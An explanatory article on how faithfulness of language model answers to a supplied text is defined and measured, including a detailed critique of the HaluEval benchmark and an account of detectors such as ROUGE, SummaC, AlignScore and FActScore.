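# Faithfulness of Language Model Answers to Long, Informal and Multi-Turn Source Text, and How It Is Measured

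## What does it mean for an answer to be faithful to a supplied text?

In research on language models, an answer is faithful when every claim in it is supported by the text supplied with the question. People who ask a model about a report, a contract, a meeting transcript or a long chat history expect the answer to come from that text. Sometimes the answer contradicts the text or adds a detail that appears nowhere in it, and researchers usually call such a claim a hallucination. They also use that word for false statements about the world, which are a different fault and need a different test.

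### How a model answers from a text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its input, the prompt, contains the instructions, the question and any text the user supplies. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can read at once. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on documents of up to 32,000 tokens (around 24,000 words), with an average of 2,500 tokens.

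Models acquire this ability by learning to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. This training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, and many facts from the text end up in them. Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights, with no document in the prompt. Jacovi and colleagues point out that next-token prediction encourages text that is plausible in general, rather than text that agrees with a particular document. Later stages of training push models towards such agreement, but imperfectly. An answer can therefore draw on the prompt or the weights, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone which one a given detail came from.

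The supplied text, or source text, takes different forms. In summarisation, it is the document to be shortened, and in document question answering, it may be a file the user attached. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages that look relevant and places them in the prompt, so the user may never see the source. In a conversation, earlier turns from both the user and the model become source text for later ones. If a user mentions a nut allergy in the second message, a recipe in the tenth should not contain nuts.

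### Faithfulness and factuality

Suppose a village newsletter prints this notice:

> The Mill Lane footbridge reopened on 3 May after six weeks of repairs. The council paid £40,000 for the work. Cyclists must still dismount.

Suppose also that the price is a misprint. The council really paid £48,000, and it closed the bridge because the deck had rotted, which the notice does not mention. Here are four things a model might write when someone asks about the bridge:

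| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the notice** | "The bridge reopened on 3 May." | "The repairs cost £40,000." |
| **Unfaithful to the notice** | "The repairs cost £48,000." | "Flood damage had closed the bridge." |

An answer is faithful if the source text supports its claims, and factual if its claims are true of the world, whatever the source text says. Suppose a newsletter reports that repairs cost £40,000 when they actually cost £48,000. An answer that repeats the newsletter's figure is faithful but false, while one that gives the correct figure is unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of model-written summaries, includes a simpler example in which "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination because the source passage says that water has a smell.

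A text can support an answer that doesn't repeat its wording. Six weeks before 3 May is 22 March, so "the bridge was closed throughout April" is faithful to the notice, even though the word "April" isn't in it.

Researchers disagree about whether a claim that is true but unsupported by the supplied text is a fault. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) treated it as one in *RAGTruth*, a collection of almost 18,000 model answers with hand-marked errors. If a model wrote that a restaurant takes credit cards and the supplied data didn't mention payment, their annotators marked a hallucination, even where the claim might well be true. Niu and colleagues argued that models make many mistakes over such details, partly because parametric knowledge goes out of date, and that RAG systems are usually instructed not to add unsourced facts. But they also tagged these cases separately, so that anyone with a less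 strict application can exclude them. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took the more relaxed view that true background knowledge can improve a summary, as some knowledge of the game improves a sports report.

How an answer is judged depends on what the person asking wanted, so whoever designs a test has to settle that in advance. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate this with a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would say this contradicts the source, while a researcher in general question answering would call it correct. Liu and colleagues want the designers of every test to state what answers are checked against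 (the passage or the world) and which takes priority when the two conflict.

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary either. According to Liu and colleagues, "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence, and later widened to cover false statements generally. Jacovi and colleagues treat faithfulness as a kind of factuality, "with respect to given context". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that a model states with confidence, but only 35% of the 91 papers they audited define it as a confident or plausible error. Under their definition, "I am not sure, but maybe a flood" is not a hallucination, even though the notice does not support the guess.

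### Contradictions, additions and omissions

"The repairs cost £48,000" conflicts with a figure in the notice, so it is a contradiction. "Flood damage had closed the bridge" conflicts with nothing in the notice, which gives no cause for the closure. It is an unsupported addition, a claim that the source text neither states nor implies. Either label can apply to a true or a false claim (here the contradiction happens to be true and the addition false). Additions take more work to check, because one line of the source can expose a contradiction, but confirming an addition means establishing that no line supports it, which is slow in a document of 24,000 words. Additions were also more common than contradictions in RAGTruth, especially in question answering. In some borderline cases, several models treated an empty field in a restaurant's data as a "no", and Niu and colleagues classed the resulting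 claims as additions, with a tag to mark the cause.

Researchers call the two faults "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination. The distinction goes back to Maynez and colleagues, who drew it a little differently. Their intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the source, and their extrinsic ones bring in material from outside it. For example, one system summarised an article about London's mayoral race with the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic in their sense because the article mentions Khan and mentions a mayor, but it is an addition by the definitions above because nothing in the article denies that Khan once held the office.

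Three annotators checked each one-sentence summary of 500 BBC articles in that study. All four systems, now long obsolete, hallucinated in more than 70% of their summaries. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic material was false. The annotators also found hallucinations in 77% of the summaries written by journalists. The dataset uses each article's opening sentence as its summary. Journalists put facts there that the rest of the article does not repeat, so even entirely accurate summaries can have a high rate of unfaithfulness.

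*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) supplied the wording that most later work uses to define two kinds of hallucination. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations cannot be verified from it. For example, if an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination.

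*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefined them. An intrinsic hallucination is anything inconsistent with the input, including unsupported additions, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. If a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination. Under these definitions, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as host of the latest Summer Games, because the answer matches what it learned. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same definitions and uses RAGTruth to test intrinsic hallucination, although most of the errors in RAGTruth are additions, which are extrinsic under the 2022 survey's definitions.

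Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, instead divide hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Their faithfulness category includes disobeying the user's instruction and conflicting with the model's own earlier output, as well as going beyond the supplied material. A figure for "intrinsic" or "faithfulness" hallucination is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose definition was used.

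Omission is a separate fault from unfaithfulness. If a cyclist asks what the notice means for them and is told only that the bridge has reopened, the answer is faithful because the notice supports every claim in it, but the cyclist may then ride straight across. To find the problem, a checker has to start from the source and look for what the answer leaves out.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 clinical notes that a model wrote from consultation transcripts, looking for both unsupported sentences and omissions. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no basis in the transcript. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) held clinically relevant information that the note lacked. The raw counts are easier to compare than the percentages, which have different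 denominators, the second of which includes clinically irrelevant sentences. The doctors judged 84 of the unsupported sentences and 286 of the omissions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

A test that ignores omission can also reward evasive answers. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks why a company's revenue fell and gets the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This reply is fully grounded but useless, and their leaderboard disqualifies answers like it.

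### The unit of judgement

Hallucinations can be counted by answer, by sentence or by claim. Jacovi and colleagues judge the whole answer and fail it if any claim is ungrounded. Asgari and colleagues judged sentences, but a sentence can hold several claims. Liu and colleagues imagine a summary that reads "TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion", written from an article that gives the same revenue figure but says the company missed expectations. Counting by claim would mark the revenue figure as correct and the statement about expectations as a contradiction.

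The finest unit is the span, the exact run of words at fault. In one RAGTruth case, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and gives weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The model promised the best pictures between weeks 20 and 32, and the annotators marked that phrase and nothing around it. (Annotators do not always agree on borderline cases, or on where a span ends.)

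The way an answer is split into claims can affect its score. *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, treats redundant claims as a defect. If the splitting step produces the same fact twice in slightly different words, that fact counts twice and distorts the score.

A hallucination rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all 20 are supported is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The same model therefore has a hallucination rate of 2% per claim, but about 33% of its answers contain at least one unsupported claim. At 100 claims per answer, the per-answer rate rises to about 87%.

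Real errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports that, in 327 records a model produced from human transcripts, an average of 2.35% of the tokens in a record were hallucinated, and 8.56% of the records contained at least one hallucination. All the hallucinated tokens were therefore in 28 records, where they made up about 27% of the text on average. The 191 unsupported sentences in the 450 clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied could be spread across as many as 191 notes (42%) or far fewer, and we can't tell which from the sentence rate alone.

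### Scoring a detector

Checking by hand is slow, so most published rates come from a detector, an automatic method that decides whether the source text supports an answer. Detectors make mistakes too, and researchers measure those mistakes against human labels. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 answers and a detector then judges the same ones:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
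|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Faithful answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of unfaithful answers that the detector flags, here 80 of 100 (80%). Specificity is the share of faithful answers that it passes, here 810 of 900 (90%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 80 of 170 (47%). Precision is low because faithful answers are so common that wrongly flagging 10% of them produces 90 false flags, more than the 80 correct ones. The detector therefore flags 17% of answers when only 10% are unfaithful. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were unfaithful, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 14%.

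F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

which comes to 59% here. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89%. That sounds fine until one notices that a detector which never flagged anything would reach 90%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes the illusion: 85% for the detector in the table and 50% for the one that never flags.

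One judge tested by Jacovi and colleagues behaved much like that idle detector. They tried seven prompts on each of three language models, using about 400 human-labelled answers, most of them grounded. With one prompt, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time but passed 98% of the ungrounded answers. Its balanced accuracy works out at 50%, no better than chance. Its F1 was 91% for detecting grounded answers and 3% for detecting ungrounded ones, so an F1 score can't be interpreted without knowing which class it refers to. Jacovi and colleagues chose their prompts by the average of the two, called macro-F1.

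Many detectors give each answer a suspicion score and leave the user to choose the threshold for flagging it. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such a detector ranks answers across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The user still needs another way to choose the threshold.

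What counts as a correctly detected span is not settled. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels mark characters, words, named entities or sentences. They also took 376 cases in which one annotator's marking lay wholly inside the combined region the other annotators had marked. These near-agreements scored 0.03 on F1 with exact boundaries and 0.61 on F1 by overlapping characters. They scored 1.00 on the paper's new metric, which counts any prediction inside the reference region as correct, but this means a prediction one character long also gets full marks.

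## What does HaluEval test, and what does a high score on it show?

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models can recognise hallucinations in text. To build a large set of labelled examples, it had ChatGPT write unfaithful answers on request. It then showed models one text at a time and asked whether the text contained a hallucination, yes or no. A high score shows that a model can recognise the errors ChatGPT was asked to write, but not that the model's own answers are faithful. In two of the three main tests, the model also never sees the passage or facts behind the correct answer.

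### Building the benchmark

HaluEval contains 35,000 examples, including 10,000 for each of three tasks. Li and colleagues built these 30,000 from the training sets of three older datasets. HotpotQA has questions, short answers and Wikipedia passages that support them. OpenDialKG has conversations with background facts attached, and CNN/Daily Mail has news articles with summaries. Each example already had a correct answer, reply or summary, so Li and colleagues only had to add a hallucinated one.

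ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model of 2023) wrote the hallucinated counterparts. For question answering, its prompt contained a passage, a question, the right answer, an instruction to write a plausible but factually incorrect answer, and worked examples. In one example, according to the passage, drivers can reach a byway that starts south of Morehead, Kentucky, from U.S. Highway 60, and Morehead is on US 60, "the historic Midland Trail". The question is which highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also called the Midland Trail. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the hallucinated answer is "U.S. Highway 70".

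The prompts listed several patterns for ChatGPT to follow, which differed by task:

| Task | Pattern | What ChatGPT had to write | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Comprehension | An answer that misunderstands the question | 2,280 |
| | Factualness | An answer that contradicts the passage or invents something | 1,378 |
| | Specificity | An answer that is too general or too specific | 5,102 |
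| | Inference | An answer that does not follow from the passage | 1,240 |
| Dialogue | Extrinsic-soft | A reply with a very similar name swapped in | 8,330 |
| | Extrinsic-hard | A reply with a dissimilar name swapped in | 1,196 |
| | Extrinsic-grouped | A reply with a different type of thing swapped in | 474 |
| Summaries | Factual | A true summary with details the article does not support | 2,614 |
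| | Non-factual | A summary with false information | 3,562 |
| | Intrinsic | A summary that contradicts the article | 3,824 |

Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT each instruction twice, once in full ("one-pass") and once in parts over several messages ("conversational"). This produced two candidate answers for every example, and ChatGPT then chose between them. The filtering prompt told it to select the correct answer, and the prompt's worked examples paired a right answer with a wrong one. In the real cases both answers were hallucinated, so ChatGPT would tend to pick whichever looked more like the truth. Li and colleagues intended this because they wanted a hard test.

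Some of the labels may be wrong. Li and colleagues describe no human check of the 30,000 task examples, and they concede that the generated text still needs quality control. The filter may make mislabelling more common. If one of ChatGPT's two attempts happened to be correct, a filter designed to pick the correct answer should select it, and the benchmark would then count it as a hallucination. The specificity pattern, which covers just over half of the question-answering samples, can also lead the benchmark to count faithful answers as hallucinations. "A federal highway" would be too general an answer to the question about Zilpo Road, but the passage supports it, so by the definitions above it is faithful but unhelpful.

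The remaining 5,000 examples are ordinary ChatGPT replies to general requests, with no source text. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each of the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset three times, then kept the 5,000 whose three replies were least alike in meaning. They chose these because earlier work had suggested that hallucinations tend to occur when a model's replies diverge. Three annotators judged each reply, using a search engine where necessary, and the majority decided. They marked 977 replies (19.5%) as containing hallucinations. One of these answered a request for the oldest photo of a cat with an 1840 daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon". Agreement between annotators was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.811 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

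The 19.5% is not a base rate for ChatGPT, because Li and colleagues chose these requests for the inconsistency of the replies. The rate for the other 47,000 was probably lower. It is also mostly a measure of factuality, since the annotators had no source text to compare the replies with. (HaluEval 2.0, a later benchmark from the same line of work, tests factuality too.)

Scores on the general replies are easy to misread as well. A judge that answered "no" every time would be right about 80.5% of the time. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, the best of 11 models scored 80.42% and ChatGPT scored 79.44%. (A second table in the same paper gives ChatGPT 86.22%, without explaining the difference.)

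### Only the summary test includes the source

For each task example, Li and colleagues picked either the correct or the hallucinated version at random, so guessing would score about 50%. These were ChatGPT's results in 2023:

| Task | What the judge saw | Accuracy | With retrieved facts | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Question and answer | 62.59% | 76.83% | 59.58% |
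| Dialogue | Earlier turns and reply | 72.40% | 73.80% | 71.39% |
| Summaries | Article and summary | 58.53% | not tested | 61.21% |

Claude 2 scored highest on question answering, at 69.78%, and GPT-3 scored close to 50% on all three tasks. Alpaca, a small open model, scored 6.68% on question answering. Random guessing would score about 50%, so Alpaca probably failed to give a usable "yes" or "no" in most cases. All these models are now obsolete.

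The second column matters most here because the question-answering judge received no passage, as the prompts in Li and colleagues' appendix show. A model asked whether "U.S. Highway 70" is a hallucinated answer had to know about roads in Kentucky or guess. The task therefore tests parametric knowledge, and a high score on it is little evidence that a model can compare an answer with a text.

The dialogue judge did see the earlier turns, which are a kind of source text, but not the background facts. In the worked example, a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight*. The correct reply names Christopher Nolan and the hallucinated one names Steven Spielberg. Nothing in the earlier turns shows which reply is correct, so the judge again has to rely on what it already knows.

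When Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT relevant facts from Wikipedia, its accuracy on question answering rose from 62.59% to 76.83%. The second figure is closer to a measure of faithfulness checking than the first, which is their headline result, because ChatGPT had facts to check the answers against. Providing facts raised accuracy on dialogue by only 1.4 points. Asking for reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy on summaries by nearly three points and lowered it slightly on the other tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a judge find contradictions between an article and its summary, which is plausible, but a three-point change is weak evidence for it.

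In the summary test, the judge had the article, but its prompt, like those for the other two tests, also included instructions to use "world knowledge" and to look for "non-factual or hallucinated information". These instructions mix factuality with faithfulness. ChatGPT missed 3,868 hallucinated summaries, and 3,106 of them (80%) followed the "factual" pattern, in which the summary is true but goes beyond the article. A judge that checks for truth will pass such a summary even though the article doesn't fully support it. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to missing knowledge, but it seems at least as likely that ChatGPT was checking whether the summaries were true, not whether the article supported them.

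The worked example for this pattern shows how fine the distinction can be. The article is about an injured chameleon that a dog walker found in Marl Park. The hallucinated summary places the park in Cardiff, which the article does not mention, and states as fact that the owners abandoned the animal, which an inspector in the article raises only as a possibility. But the summary that Li and colleagues present as right says the chameleon was found in Cardiff Bay, which the article does not mention either. Maynez and colleagues had already found unsupported details in most of the journalists' summaries they checked.

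The printed counts of missed summaries can't be right. Li and colleagues report 3,106 missed summaries of the "factual" pattern, but the whole benchmark has only 2,614, and the test should have included only about half of those. Swapped pattern labels would not explain the discrepancy, because the test should have included only about 1,900 summaries of even the largest pattern. The claim that true but unsupported summaries were the hardest to catch may still hold, but these two tables don't establish it.

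If about 5,000 of the 10,000 summaries in the test were hallucinated, ChatGPT caught only 23% of them. Its accuracy of 58.53% means it made 4,147 errors in all, so it also wrongly flagged about 280 correct summaries, or 6%. It therefore accepted most of the summaries, hallucinated or not. The same calculation for dialogue shows that ChatGPT flagged replies much more often, catching 82% of the hallucinated ones but also flagging 37% of the correct ones.

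### Telling the answers apart by length

In *ChainPoll*, which introduces a detection method of that name, Friel and Sanyal (2023) considered HaluEval as a test set but rejected it, partly because of the length of its answers. In the question-answering part, hallucinated answers averaged 66 characters and correct ones 14. Of the correct answers, 90% were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones.

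From these figures one can build a detector that reads neither the source nor the question. It flags every answer of 25 characters or more. It will catch 95% of the hallucinated answers and pass 90% of the correct ones, so on an even mix its accuracy is

(95% + 90%) / 2 = 92.5%

ChatGPT scored 62.59% on HaluEval's question-answering task and 76.83% when given the retrieved facts. Any judge that scores below about 92% does worse than one that looks only at the length of the answer.

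The length gap comes partly from the prompt. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT that a hallucinated answer could have only about five more words than the right one. Five English words take up roughly 30 characters, enough to roughly triple the length of a 14-character answer. The average gap was 52 characters, or eight to nine words, so ChatGPT also exceeded the limit. The specificity pattern may have contributed, since the obvious way to make an answer too specific is to add detail. The right and wrong answers in the Highway 70 example are equally long. In an example more typical of the data, the question is whether two canals are the same length, and the hallucinated answer gives the length of each in both miles and kilometres.

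Friel and Sanyal mistakenly describe the correct answers as ChatGPT completions "generated in the ordinary manner". Li and colleagues took them from HotpotQA. This makes the problem worse, because all the correct answers are in the clipped style of an older dataset and all the hallucinated ones are ChatGPT's prose. A detector could therefore score well by recognising ChatGPT's style. Friel and Sanyal had a commercial interest, as they worked for Galileo, which sells hallucination detection, and they were proposing their own benchmark. But HaluEval is public, so anyone can check the lengths of its answers.

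The models of 2023 evidently did not use the shortcut, or they would have scored much higher. The risk is greater for detectors trained on HaluEval, because training rewards any feature that separates hallucinated samples from real ones. When Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the correct version of each text for comparison, its accuracy on question answering fell to 49.19%. They concluded that the hallucinated samples were too similar to the real ones to tell apart, but the difference in length casts doubt on this explanation, because always picking the shorter answer would have worked nearly every time.

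Friel and Sanyal report lengths for question answering only. The summary prompt had the same five-word allowance, but five words matter much less in a summary of several sentences. The dialogue prompt had no length limit, but swapping one name for another shouldn't change the length much.

### Recognising hallucinations and avoiding them

HaluEval measures how well a model detects hallucinations in existing text. Most users care more about whether the model's own answers are faithful, and a model that is good at detecting hallucinations could still produce many of its own. Liang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested both abilities in 11 models in *UHGEval*, using Chinese news articles. In one test, a model had to say whether a continuation of an article contained hallucinations. In another, the model wrote a continuation itself, and the researchers counted how many of the continuation's keywords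 appeared in the rest of the real article.

The two GPT-4 versions scored highest on recognition, at about 57% for whole continuations. Aquila-34B, a Chinese model, scored 49.86%, which is chance. But when the models wrote their own continuations, 34% of Aquila's keywords matched the real article, the highest share of any model, compared with 28% and 31% for the two GPT-4 versions. Liang and colleagues suggest that Aquila benefited from writing less, though GPT-4's continuations were only about a character longer on average. They also point out that GPT models had seen little Chinese text in training. More seriously, the comparison is weak evidence about faithfulness because the models saw only the opening of each article and had to remember or guess the rest.

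Better evidence comes from Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, a platform that runs more than 40 safety and security tests on language models. One of these is HaluEval, with the three task sets combined in a single accuracy score. Another is FaithEval, in which models answer questions from passages that lack the answer, contradict each other or state something absurd, and have to stick to the text. The four leading commercial models in that study, from early 2025, scored as follows:

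| Model | HaluEval (recognising) | FaithEval (answering) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.37% | 63.02% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 75.04% | 58.35% |
| Grok 3 | 71.33% | 59.76% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 70.07% | 67.75% |

ChatGPT-4o was the worst of the four at recognising hallucinations and the best at answering from the passage. But across all 15 models Deniz and colleagues tested, the two scores broadly rise together, because small models tend to do badly at both. HaluEval scores can therefore separate weak models from strong ones, but they are a poor guide to which strong model will stay closest to a document.

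Scores also rose slowly as models improved. ChatGPT's three results from 2023 average 64.5%, and two years later much stronger models were only 6 to 12 points ahead. Missing source text may partly explain this. The sample question-answering prompt that Deniz and colleagues print has no passage and tells the model to judge by "world knowledge", as the original did. Any mislabelled samples would also limit the achievable score, but estimating by how much would require checking them.

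### Errors made to order and natural errors

Liang and colleagues raised the more basic objection that hallucinations written on request may not resemble the ones models produce by accident. HaluEval's prompts specify the type of error to make. A model answering normally might never misread a question the way ChatGPT did when instructed to. If so, a detector's score on HaluEval would be weak evidence of its performance in use. Friel and Sanyal gave the same concern as their main reason for rejecting the dataset.

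The objection is reasonable, but neither paper proves it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section, where they propose future work that would sort the hallucinations in several benchmarks by type and compare the distributions. The difference in length is evidence that HaluEval's question-answering data is unusual, but it is a difference between ChatGPT's errors and HotpotQA's answers. None of these studies compared requested errors with accidental ones from the same model on the same questions.

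The case for synthetic hallucinations is mainly that natural ones can be rare and take a lot of work to find. Friel and Sanyal used GPT-4 to check summaries in SummEval, an older benchmark. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 20% of the summaries by earlier models, but in only 3% of ChatGPT's summaries of the same articles. At 3%, collecting 5,000 hallucinated summaries would mean checking about 167,000, whereas ChatGPT can write 5,000 on request, each with a matching correct version.

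Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, wanted to test detectors on text from the travel company Expedia's own products, including summaries of customer-support chats, but the text contained too few hallucinations. So they had GPT-4o write some, either by changing a fact in a correct sentence or by adding to the sentence without changing it. For a sentence that gave a booking's total as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars, the first method changed the figure to 899.50, and the second added that the total was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14.

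Synthetic errors also let the experimenter control how much of a text is unfaithful. Jing and colleagues took 51 five-sentence summaries and replaced one sentence at a time with its hallucinated version, to see how a detector's score changed as the unfaithful share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Natural data would rarely supply such a series. They also found that training a small detector on synthetic errors improved its results overall, but the hallucinations in their test were synthetic too, so the gain may not carry over to natural ones. Changing a single figure in a sentence avoids HaluEval's length shortcut, but adding a clause, as GPT-4o sometimes did, could bring it back because the hallucinated version is then always longer.

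Collecting natural errors is also difficult. For UHGEval, Liang and colleagues had five Chinese models continue each news article without asking for mistakes. They took the three most fluent continuations and kept the one whose keywords matched the real article least. GPT-4 then marked the doubtful keywords, and people checked its labels. Of 17,714 candidates, 5,141 remained. The errors are natural, but the selection favours continuations that are likely to be wrong, so UHGEval, like HaluEval's 19.5%, can't give a base rate of errors. RAGTruth shows that a large collection of natural errors is possible with enough money for annotation.

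Synthetic hallucinations seem a sensible choice for training a detector or finding out which kinds of error it misses, provided the faithful and unfaithful versions match in length and style. They are much weaker evidence of what percentage of errors a detector will catch in practice. Estimating that percentage requires at least a sample of natural errors made by the same kind of model on the same kind of document.

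Some researchers now use HaluEval in a way that avoids most of these objections. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors that work from a model's internal activity, used only the passages, questions and answers from the question-answering part. Eight models received each passage with an instruction to answer strictly from it, and they replied in their own words. GPT-4o then compared each reply with the right answer, using ChatGPT's hallucinated answer from 2023 only as an example of a known wrong answer.

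Under this arrangement the errors are natural, the source is in the prompt, and the faithful and unfaithful replies come from the same model, so the earlier difference in style between them disappears. Deng and colleagues count a reply that admits ignorance as truthful, which suits a test of hallucination but lets a model do well by answering very little. They also report AUROC for their detectors, whereas earlier papers reported a model's accuracy as a judge. Two papers can therefore both report results "on HaluEval" when one tested judges on ChatGPT's invented answers without showing them the passage, and the other tested detectors on real answers to the same questions.

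## How do automatic detectors check an answer against its source, and how often are they right?

Automatic detectors range from simple counts of the words an answer shares with its source to large language models that judge whether the source supports the answer. In published tests, the best detectors score about 75% to 85% on measures where guessing would score about 50%. They do worse on long sources.

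A small example helps to show how each method works. Suppose a leisure centre posts this notice:

> The Ash Road pool closed on 4 March because a pump had failed. Staff repainted the changing rooms. The pool reopened on 18 March. Swimming lessons restart on 1 April.

A model reads the notice and writes:

> The pool was shut for two weeks because a pipe burst. Swimming lessons restart on 1 April.

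The two weeks and the date of the lessons are right, but the burst pipe contradicts the notice.

### Word overlap with a reference answer

ROUGE, a family of measures from 2004, doesn't use the source at all. It compares the answer with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Suppose the reference is "The pool was shut for two weeks because a pump failed. Swimming lessons restart on 1 April." The reference and the model's answer have 17 words each and share 15 of them in order, so the score is 15/17, or 0.88. "A broken pump kept swimmers out for a fortnight" is faithful, but it shares only two words in order with the reference. It has nine words, so its score is

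2 × 2 / (9 + 17) = 0.15

Researchers often treat any answer below 0.3 as a hallucination. By that rule the burst pipe passes and the broken pump fails.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers use this rule to label the answers on which they test other detectors. Those detectors had no source text and used signs of a model's uncertainty to guess whether its answer to a general-knowledge question was false. The study is therefore about factuality, but its lesson about labels applies to faithfulness too. Three people checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge marked.

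Janiak and colleagues then rescored the detectors using the judge's labels. The largest fall was for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's own wording was, whose AUROC dropped from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of questions, not far above chance. The paper reports a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. The usual method, dividing by the starting score, gives 31%. A few detectors did better under the new labels.

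Answer length alone identified incorrect answers nearly as well as more sophisticated methods. For answers by the model Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for the best detector. This is partly because longer answers were less accurate. When Janiak and colleagues asked for long answers instead of concise ones, accuracy fell from 70% to 60%. But ROUGE exaggerates the effect, because almost any answer of more than 100 tokens scores below 0.3. Repeating an answer's sentences, without changing the facts, raised one detector's measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

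ROUGE also can't monitor a system in use because, as Friel and Sanyal point out, nobody can write a reference answer in advance for every question a user might ask.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two pieces of text and estimates how likely the first is to support the second, contradict it, or do neither. Most of these models were trained on pairs of short sentences, which are very different from an article and its summary. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that when researchers first tried these models on summaries in 2019, training on the standard sentence pairs transferred poorly.

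SummaC (2022) gets around this by keeping the pieces short. It splits the source and the answer into sentences and scores every pair. In its simplest version, it takes the best support score for each answer sentence and averages them. For the pool, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Sentence in the notice | "The pool was shut for two weeks because a pipe burst." | "Swimming lessons restart on 1 April." |
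|---|---|---|
| Closed on 4 March, pump failed | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Changing rooms repainted | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reopened on 18 March | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Lessons restart on 1 April | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The two sentences' best scores are 0.03 and 0.99, so the answer gets their average, 0.51. The first sentence should score low because it wrongly blames a pipe. But the faithful sentence "The pool was shut for two weeks because a pump failed" would probably score low too. A reader needs both dates to confirm the two weeks, and they are in different source sentences, which SummaC never combines.

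AlignScore (2023), trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, compares each answer sentence with a longer chunk of the source. The whole notice, including both dates, would fit in one chunk. In a long report with the closing date on page 2 and the reopening date on page 9, the same problem would come back because the dates would be in different chunks.

### Checking one claim at a time

The answer's first sentence combines a correct duration with a wrong cause, and a single score can't separate them. FActScore (2023) has a language model break an answer into short statements that make one claim each, then reports the share of claims that have support. The pool answer contains three:

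- The pool was shut for two weeks.
- A burst pipe caused the closure.
- Swimming lessons restart on 1 April.

Two of the three claims have support, so the score is 0.67. FActScore checks claims against an outside source such as Wikipedia, so it tests factuality. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, uses the same procedure to check claims against the passages that a RAG system retrieved. *GSAR* (2026) objects that such scores give every supported claim equal credit, whether its evidence is a tool-verified value or general domain knowledge.

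Belikova and Rykov also warn that two claim-based scores aren't interchangeable if they come from different rules for splitting an answer into claims, even when the claims are checked in a similar way.

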